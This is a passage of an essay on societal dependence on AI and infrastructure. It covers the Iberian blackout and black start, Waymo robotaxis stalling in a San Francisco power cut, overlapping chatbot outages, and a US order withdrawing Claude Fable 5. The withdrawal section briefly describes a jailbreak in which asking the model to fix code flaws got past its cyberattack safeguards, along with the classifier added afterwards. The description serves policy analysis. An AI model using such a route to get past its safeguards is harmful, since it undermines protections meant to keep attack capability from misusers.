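Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition. It could do this only because it still had another way to manage the records, and staff who understood them. Nothing in its account suggests that the engineers needed an AI model to find or fix the fault. If they had needed one that ran in Northern Virginia and used DynamoDB, diagnosis could have taken much longer than 50 minutes.

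### How the Iberian grid collapsed

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) gives the lost demand as 25,638 megawatts (MW) in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate, led by people from two operators the blackout had not affected. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel found no single cause and described the event as the first of its kind. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) notes that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generating and distribution companies.

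The problem was excessive voltage. Voltage on a grid depends on the balance of reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A high-voltage line that carries little ordinary power can supply more reactive power than it absorbs. Many generators can absorb reactive power, and so can devices called shunt reactors, which Spanish operators switch on and off manually.

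In the half hour before the blackout, power and frequency twice began swinging back and forth. Operators responded by connecting more lines, reducing the flow to France and changing how one of the links to France worked. This stopped the swings but raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors because voltages were low during the swings. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators didn't have time to connect the rest.

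Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) gives the example of a plant with a power factor of 0.98, which absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for every MW it generates. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds, so at that ratio the grid lost about 100 MVAr of absorption as the voltage was rising.

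At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because its protection equipment detected too high a voltage. The plants connected through it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 units of reactive power. Losing that absorption raised the voltage elsewhere, so other plants disconnected, which raised it further. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and plants across five provinces supplying another 928 MW followed a second after that. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, the whole system was down.

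The voltage on the main grid beside the Granada transformer was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. But protection equipment responds to the voltage where it is installed, which may be on the other side of a transformer and which operators in the control room often can't see. Albustami and Taha therefore argue that operators should calculate how close each plant is to disconnecting, as well as watching the voltage on the main lines. They tested a method for doing this on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, but not on the real Spanish grid. The method flagged every event that set off a further disconnection within the time protection equipment takes to act.

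Both countries' emergency plans automatically cut off some customers, as designed. The plans were meant for a shortage of generation, when cutting demand brings it back into line with supply. But disconnecting customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so in this case it tended to raise the voltage.

Unlike the Amazon outage, the Iberian blackout was partly caused by too little automation. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only equipment that responded automatically to voltage could have limited the rise. People were essential to the recovery, but they could not have stopped the collapse once it had begun.

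### The black start

Most power stations need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and control systems, and they normally take it from the grid. After a total blackout, they therefore cannot restart until the grid has power again, which normally comes from those same stations. Operators restore power with a black start, using generators that need no outside electricity, or by drawing it from a neighbouring grid that still works.

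A black-start plant first supplies a short stretch of line and a small group of customers, called an island. Operators add lines, power stations and customers a little at a time, because supply has to match demand at every moment. To join two islands, operators match their voltage and frequency, then wait until the alternating currents are in step before closing the switch between them.

Spain began its restart with electricity from France and Morocco, then black-started several of its hydroelectric plants. Portugal, whose only neighbour is Spain, had to restart by itself. The times below come mainly from the preliminary chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published eleven days after the blackout.

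| Local time in Spain | Time since the collapse | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | First line from France live again |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | Link to Morocco live again |
| About 13:30 | 1 hour | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 13:35 | 1 hour | Eastern link to France live again |
| 15:30 | 3 hours | Eight black-start islands working in Spain |
| 16:11 | 3 hours 38 minutes | First Portuguese plant starts, after failed attempts |
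| 17:26 | 4 hours 53 minutes | Second Portuguese plant starts, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | 6 hours | First line from Spain to Portugal live again |
| 21:35 | 9 hours | Southern high-capacity line to Portugal live again |
| 00:22 | 12 hours | Portugal's transmission grid restored |
| About 04:00 | 15½ hours | Spain's transmission grid restored |

The figure of eight islands comes from Power Peak Digest. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reported that 99.95% of demand was back by 7 a.m., though restoring the transmission grid did not mean that every home had power.

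Portugal's experience is a better guide than Spain's to restarting a grid without help. Portugal took more than three and a half hours to achieve its first successful start, and it still needed the lines from Spain to speed up the recovery. It finished before Spain, but that doesn't show that outside help made no difference, because Spain had more than four times as much demand to reconnect. If France and Morocco had also lost power, Spain would have had to rely entirely on its own black-start plants.

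heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that, according to the final report, some black-start units failed to start, and several distribution companies and large users had trouble communicating with each other. The panel recommended better testing of black-start plants, among other measures. Digital Substation, an engineering publication, describes mandatory tests every three years, or sooner if a plant's voltage control or protection changes significantly. Operators rarely use these plants, so a fault can go unnoticed between tests.

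People without power used candles and small generators. The blackout may have killed at least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal, through causes such as fires and exhaust fumes. The recovery was still fast for a failure on this scale. Engineers had working power stations, undamaged lines and two neighbouring grids to draw on.

### What a black start for AI would require

If all of an AI company's data centres shut down, along with the services they rely on, restarting them would first require a lot of electricity. When Facebook's backbone failed, power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts, and the company worried that restoring it all at once could damage electrical systems. A large grid can absorb such a jump if engineers spread it out, but on a small black-start island the same jump might cause a second collapse. Grid operators would therefore have good reason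 to reconnect data centres late in the recovery, after hospitals and water pumps.

Cooling would have to come next, because without it the AI chips would soon overheat and have to shut down again. The pumps and chillers have their own control systems. If those depend on software in another data centre, or need a remote login to start, the restart still has a circular dependency, which now includes another building.

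The engineers would then need a network and a way to identify themselves. Facebook's emergency connection failed along with its main one, and AWS's customers could not log in because the login service used the database that had failed. A company could keep emergency passwords and encryption keys on paper or on a separate device in a safe, and run its emergency network over another company's lines. These precautions only help if staff have checked recently that they work.

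A model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, are easier to restore in one respect, because any intact copy of the file is as good as the original. But the file is useless without the software that runs the model, and a company afraid of theft will probably have encrypted the file and restricted who can open it. The more working systems it takes to unlock the weights, the harder they are to recover in an emergency. After its own outage, Facebook judged that daily security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is probably right for a social network, but less obviously right for a model that hospitals or power companies couldn't do without.

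AI services would be easier to restart than a grid in some ways. One data centre could restart and serve users without synchronising with any other, and a company could start with a smaller model that needs fewer machines. The company would still have to limit demand, because users and programs would all try to reconnect at once. A repaired system can stay unusable for hours if its operators let everything reconnect together, as happened with AWS's leases.

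Staff who can carry out a recovery may be the hardest thing to secure. AWS's engineers had no written recovery procedure and had to work one out during the outage, which they could do because they understood how the leases worked. An engineer who normally asks an AI model to read the error logs and propose a fix may never have needed that understanding. A copy of the model on separate hardware would help if it needed none of the systems under repair. Without such a copy, somebody has to be able to make the repair unaided.

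A company could find out by shutting down one data centre completely and timing the restart, with staff using no AI and no tools that run elsewhere. Facebook had practised something like this for years in its "storm" drills, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It credited the drills with helping it restore its services safely in 2021, but it had never practised losing the backbone. A drill at one site would also miss any dependence on sites that were still running. A full test would require switching everything off, which a company with customers is unlikely to do. A partial substitute is to disconnect the chosen site from all the others before the drill, so that any hidden dependence on them causes a failure during it.

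The most dangerous circular dependence would be between AI and electricity. Data centres already need the grid. If grid operators came to need AI models to plan a restart or balance the islands of restored supply, and those models ran only in data centres without their own power, neither the grid nor the models could restart without the other. In April 2025, operators could begin restoring the Iberian grid with hydroelectric power and a line from France. Avoiding the circular dependence would require keeping the ability to begin a black start that way, with operators who have practised it without AI.

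## Many AI systems down at once: robotaxis in December 2025, chatbots in September 2026

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many of the city's driverless taxis stopped in the road (Fortune, 2025). The taxis had battery power and working software, but they were waiting for advice from remote staff, and too many had requested it at once. Nine months later, on 3 September 2026, the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had faults within the same few hours. No common cause has been confirmed, but some people suspected that users leaving two failed services had overloaded the third. In both cases, the problem may have been that the fallback could handle ordinary failures but not many at once.

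### Why the robotaxis stopped

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the taxis. Its driving software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. If the software is unsure that it is safe to go, it can send a remote assistant a request to confirm, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks early on out of caution, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

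Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights went dark around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The sun set at about the same time, which may have made unlit junctions harder to judge, though Waymo's account doesn't mention it. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It had waited partly because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, according to a report by The Voice of San Francisco on a city hearing the following March. It also hadn't wanted to cancel trips under way.

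Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. Over the whole day, the fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. It also logged 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted two minutes or more and that, under the regulator's definition, a car could not end without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to fetch or move the car in the rest, which the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts at 63 or more. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark lights, since heavy traffic can also hold a car for two minutes. The count also doesn't show how long the cars were in the way, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing.

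The power cut led the cars to send more requests to their remote assistants and also slowed the replies. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks, which the cars need to reach those assistants. In a local news report reposted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson acknowledged that poor connections had delayed some confirmations. Waymo had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because some of its depots had also lost power.

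According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, some stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars before others could move. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car as a separate case.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from its cars, and each car's software determines whether to take the advice. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The number on duty on the night of the blackout may have been different.

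One assistant for every 43 cars, or a team of 70 for 3,000 cars, is plenty if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each car needs an assistant's attention 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 of the 3,000 cars would be getting help at any moment, and chance alone would hardly ever push that number above 50.

If a blackout makes 800 of the cars need attention 10% of the time, those cars occupy 80 assistants. The other 2,200 occupy 22, so the company needs 102 assistants and has 70. The queue then grows for as long as the blackout lasts. The percentages are invented, but they show that assistants can fall behind even when most of the fleet behaves as usual and nine in ten of the affected cars need no help at any given moment.

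All the cars ran the same software, with the same rule for how much uncertainty should trigger a query, so the dark streets led them to send the same query. In the terms of common-cause analysis, the blackout was the root cause and the shared software was the coupling factor. Human drivers also get confused at dark junctions, but each of 829 ordinary taxis would have had a driver on the spot to resolve the problem.

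Like Waymo, robotaxi operators around the world rely on remote staff to varying degrees, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive because many of them would be idle on a normal day. With my invented numbers, that would be 72 people on a team of 102.

### The overload reaches the fire service

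When the assistants fell behind, the city had to take over their work. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments, gives the city's account. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes.

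A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked a street near a burning building, and a dispatcher trying to get it moved was still on hold ten minutes after the first call. Firefighters had to move a third so that more crews could get to the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The fire service was also busier than usual, because power cuts trap people in lifts and set off alarms. It received 801 calls in 24 hours, against a daily average of 507.

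The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending a taxi service stops new trips, but the cars already on the street still have to be brought back. According to the filing, city records can't separate problems caused by the cars from those caused by the blackout, and busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

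The emergency line had also failed on a quieter day in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. The blackout therefore doesn't fully explain the line's failures.

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. It has since added an alarm for sudden rises in cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director explains that cars in such a region no longer need to request help with dark lights. This should work for the next blackout, but it works by reducing requests to people, and it covers a problem that Waymo now knows about. An earthquake could present every car with a different unfamiliar problem, and the same assistants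 would receive all the requests.

### Three chatbots in one morning

The faults of 3 September 2026 affected Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. The start times for Claude and Grok below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the later Claude times come from a copy of Anthropic's status updates in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). For OpenAI, the start time comes from WIRED and the status updates from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The end time for Grok is its start time plus the 3 hours 37 minutes that eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* took from SpaceXAI's own record.

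| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok goes down |
| 6:41 | Anthropic announces that it has found the cause |
| 7:43 | A routing error begins at OpenAI |
| 8:25 | Only two Claude models still have errors |
| 8:50 | OpenAI has applied a fix and is watching the recovery |
| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
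| 10:07 | Grok's outage ends |

These failures varied in severity. Grok's record lists an outage, while Anthropic reported "elevated errors", meaning that some requests failed and others got through. OpenAI's fault made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users. Anthropic's list of affected models included several of its most capable ones, so a customer who kept an older Claude model as a backup might have lost both the main model and the backup. Google's Gemini may have had a milder problem. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, reports that outside monitoring showed a short rise in failures, though Google posted no incident.

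SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to "our impacted compute partners", without naming them, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's partners. ITPro reported in May that Anthropic was renting "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres.

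### Shared machines, or users on the move?

A fault in Memphis could explain both the Grok and Claude outages. They began within seven minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents machines from the company that runs Grok. IsDown's AI-written summary mentions overload errors, which would fit a company that had suddenly lost part of its computing power. The gradual recovery would fit too, since Anthropic also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft and could have moved work to them.

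However, if Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Grok runs somewhere else, and a fault confined to Colossus 1 would not have stopped it. A shared fault would have to be in something that serves more than one building, such as a power supply or a network, unless Anthropic also rents machines elsewhere in Memphis. Anthropic attributed its trouble to infrastructure issues, according to eWeek, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an outside cause when WIRED asked. These statements are weak evidence either way, because a company might well prefer not to blame the supplier it rents computers from.

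Shared machines don't obviously explain the failure of ChatGPT, which came 80 minutes after Claude's. ITPro describes a theory among users that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The order of events fits this theory, but the symptoms fit it less well. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), another AI-written summary, mentions failed logins and "404" errors, which normally mean that a server can't find the page requested. An overloaded server more often reports that it is busy or doesn't answer. These symptoms fit the explanation OpenAI's spokesperson gave WIRED, a routing error, which sends requests to the wrong place.

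A weaker version of the theory could still be true. A surge of new users might have led OpenAI's engineers or automatic systems to redirect traffic, and the redirection might have gone wrong. On its status page, OpenAI marks a write-up of the incident as published, but no company has publicly linked its fault to another's. Hourly counts of requests at each company would greatly help to settle the question.

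### How unlikely is a coincidence?

AI services fail often enough that some overlaps must happen by chance. On the same day as the main Claude fault, IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) recorded a separate 22-minute fault. OpenAI has had outages unrelated to its rivals. OpenAI (2026) traced a half-hour fault in March to an internal scheduling system that ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced available capacity.

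The best-known count comes from Ookla, which owns Downdetector, a website where people report faults. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, the company examined 471 days of American reports, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, and counted a severe day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

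These figures do not necessarily show a collapse in reliability. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and the other three for 12. The count also measures complaints, and NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* warns that it does not measure uptime. A service with a median of 20 reports a day needs only 201 for a severe day, while one with a median of 1,000 needs more than 10,000. If the median covers the whole period, a service that gained many users towards the end would pass the threshold more easily in 2026 than in 2025, even if it was no less reliable.

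The figures still allow a rough estimate of coincidence. Suppose Claude has 39 severe days in a 90-day quarter, and ChatGPT and Grok have four each, which is the average for Ookla's other three services. (Ookla's count left Grok out, so its four is a guess.) If their faults are independent, the chance that all three have a severe day on the same date is

39/90 × 4/90 × 4/90 ≈ 0.0009

or about once in three years. If Claude's 39 is inflated and its true figure is also four, the answer is once in about 30 years. Overlap within the same few hours would be rarer still.

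If one fault in Memphis hit both Claude and Grok, only the timing of ChatGPT's fault has to be a coincidence. The chance of a severe day for ChatGPT on any given date is 4 in 90, or about one in 22. Faults may also cluster on weekday mornings in America, when many people log on and engineers are making changes. The most likely explanation therefore seems to be a shared fault for Claude and Grok and an unrelated routing error at OpenAI. This is still a guess, and a surge of users could have played some part.

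### When everyone has the same backup

Overload is a real danger for AI services, whether or not it happened in September. Suppose one provider handles 60 of every 100 requests and has 15% spare capacity, so it can serve 69. If its rivals, which handle the other 40, all fail and half of their users switch to it, it will receive 80 requests and have to turn away 11, or about one in seven.

This is tolerable if the refused users give up, but retries add to the load, as they did with Amazon's leases. If 80 new units arrive every minute and every refused request is retried a minute later, the provider receives 80 units in the first minute, 91 in the second and 102 in the third.

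More generally, if a provider has a share *s* of demand and a fraction *f* of its rivals' users move to it, the spare capacity it needs, as a fraction of its normal load, is

f(1 − s) / s

The provider in the example would need spare capacity equal to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6, or a third, of its normal load. The problem is worse when the surviving providers are smaller. If the 60% provider fails and half its users turn to rivals that normally carry 40 units of load, the rivals face 70 units. With 15% spare capacity they can serve 46, so they refuse about a third of all requests. They would need 75% spare capacity to serve everyone, and AI chips are too expensive for many companies to leave that many idle.

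Services can fail together in this way even if they share no data centre, supplier or code, because customers of one switch to another when it fails. A hospital that pays for a second AI provider as a backup has made a sensible plan, but a thousand other customers may have made the same plan with the same provider. Each can test its failover on an ordinary day and find that it works. The plans fail only when everyone uses them at once, which no single customer can test.

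Providers could reduce the disruption by limiting new users, moving some requests to smaller models that need less computing power, or serving hospitals and power companies first. They would have to decide beforehand whom to prioritize. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it was setting up a similar system to rank its own problems by urgency. A customer could also pay to reserve capacity with its second provider, or keep a model on its own machines, where it would not compete with other customers for capacity.

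### 13 November 2026: overlapping faults with one known link

Another cluster of faults followed in November. Microsoft's email and office services began to fail on 12 November, and the trouble continued into the next day. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that it lasted more than 12 hours. Microsoft blamed server problems and acknowledged that some of its early attempts to restore service had not worked as expected.

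Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports two faults in Claude on 13 November. Users had trouble logging in from 9:58 a.m. UTC, and two hours later Anthropic said this fault was over. At 1:09 p.m. it acknowledged a wider problem affecting the chatbot, the programming tool Claude Code and the interface that other companies' software uses. That problem lasted until 3:38 p.m. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, also reported a fault in one of its services that day, which NewsBricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026) describes as a separate incident.

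Only one link between the outages is established. Anthropic confirmed that Microsoft's outage disrupted the connector that lets Claude search a user's Microsoft email and calendar. It did not attribute Claude's own faults to Microsoft, and Jagran Josh's *Is Claude AI Down?* (2026) also found that the company had drawn no connection with the login problem. A Claude user who wanted help with an email could have run into both problems in the same afternoon.

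The reported damage came mostly from the loss of email. British police forces could not receive crime reports online and asked people with urgent matters to telephone the emergency services. Pharmacists warned that prescriptions might be late because the health service's email was affected. The reports on Claude describe frustrated users and programmers, but no comparable problems in police work or medicine. In late 2026, losing email for a morning seems to have disrupted essential services more than losing Claude for a morning, although news coverage is a poor measure of dependence. A hospital, for example, might not announce that it had been relying on a chatbot.

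## A model withdrawn by government order: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone for more than two weeks. This was a withdrawal that only the US government could end, unlike the chatbot faults of that September.

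The disruption seems to have been small, largely because the models were so new that hardly anyone depended on them yet. A government that gave the same order after five years of use would face a much harder choice.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Both came out on Tuesday 9 June.

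By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had found a way to jailbreak Fable, which means wording requests so that they get past the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials that night. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time officials gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

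The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order also treated giving access to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so it covered many of Anthropic's staff. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, which comes from a 2018 law. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because people use AI models remotely and the regulations don't control remote access.

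Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script that greeted Fable about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even checking every account holder's passport would have missed some foreign users. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build models into their internal tools, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to it.

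### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter described a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

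Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports part of the government's case. The company says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model behind safeguards, and somebody had got past one of them within two days. Officials had reason to worry about which safeguards people would get past next. Switching a model off also doesn't undo attacks it has already helped to carry out, so waiting for proof of harm could have meant acting too late.

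Anthropic objected on the night of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

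Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but some outsiders agreed with its view. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

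The tests are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about the next jailbreak, which probably worried officials more. The government may also have had other information. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor couldn't establish why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

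Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this was connected to the June order. On the public evidence, the jailbreak alone looks like a weak reason to withdraw the model from everyone, though the general worry about Fable's abilities was reasonable.

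### What people used instead

Anthropic's other models stayed up, including Opus 4.8, which is less capable than Fable. According to Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter, new sessions opened with the user's default model or with Opus 4.8. Other companies' software did not switch automatically in this way. A program that requested Fable by name received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, and somebody had to change the program unless a fallback was already set up. Some companies may not have known they were using Fable, because their software adopts the latest model automatically. The National Law Review advised companies to check for this.

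Buying the model from a second supplier would not have helped, because customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds lost it too. Having three suppliers of one model is good protection against a fire in a data centre, but if a government bans the model, all three stop supplying it together (β = 1).

The sudden move to Opus 4.8 could have overloaded it. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4594* (2026) records errors on that model that began about four minutes after Willison's script failed and lasted eight minutes. But IsDown (2026) lists six other faults on Opus 4.8 in the previous two weeks, so the timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic could presumably also run Opus on the computers that Fable no longer needed, whereas in an ordinary outage the failed service's computers are often unavailable.

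Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Nolan's report of his remarks gives no example of a hospital that couldn't manage without it. Three days is long enough to try a new model, but not to retrain staff around it or get rid of what was used before.

### What it took to bring the models back

To restore the model, Anthropic had to satisfy the government. Its technical staff met officials almost daily, and its engineers trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. At launch, Anthropic had said that Fable's safeguards caught some harmless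 requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic had therefore agreed to block behaviour that it considered routine defensive work, even though this made the product slightly worse. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell what else it would have to do. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the Commerce Department had tested other models against the same standard.

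The order may have slowed its own resolution by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, since some of those employees could presumably have helped test the new safeguards. They regained access to Mythos only on 26 June, under the letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

That letter also let approved organisations use Mythos again. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), these were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who received it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, counts 18 days that Fable was offline before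 the controls were withdrawn.

### If people had used the model for years

Opus 4.8 was a good fallback partly because companies had been using it the week before. After five years with one model, a company would have written its instructions to suit that model, tested its software with it and trained staff to notice its usual mistakes. The developer would probably have retired the previous model, so customers would have to move to something they had never used for that work.

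Suppose an insurer uses a model for 200 tasks, and moving each one to a replacement takes one person two days of adjusting and checking. A team of ten would need eight weeks to move them all. The Fable withdrawal lasted 18 days, 12 of them working days, so the team would have moved only 60 tasks before it ended. A hospital might need longer, because it would have to show that the replacement was safe for patients.

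An order against every model from one provider would be worse. The provider's customers could overload its rivals, as in an outage, but the surge could last for months. The banned provider's chips would be idle, though, and its rivals could perhaps rent them.

An American rival might not be an adequate backup for a foreign customer either, because the same government could restrict both companies. American law is therefore a coupling factor between them, even though they share no code or data centre. An official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

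Several foreign politicians warned against relying on AI that someone else can withdraw. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. A country could keep open-weight models on its own computers as a backup, though they would have to be good enough for the work.

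### Dependence makes a dangerous model harder to switch off

Withdrawing a model can be dangerous, but sometimes it's the right response. If a model helps people attack power stations or has begun to give doctors wrong advice, somebody should be able to switch it off. Switching it off does more harm when more people depend on it, so a government or developer may leave a dangerous model running.

The argument can be put as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause a disaster if it stays on, *H* the harm the disaster would do, and *C* the cost of going without the model. Switching it off is worth it on average if

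pH > C

or if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion. If nobody depends on the model yet and losing it costs $100 million, officials should act once the probability passes 0.1%. If losing it costs $10 billion, they should wait until it passes 10%. They would then be right, by this calculation, to leave on a model with a one in twelve chance of causing a disaster.

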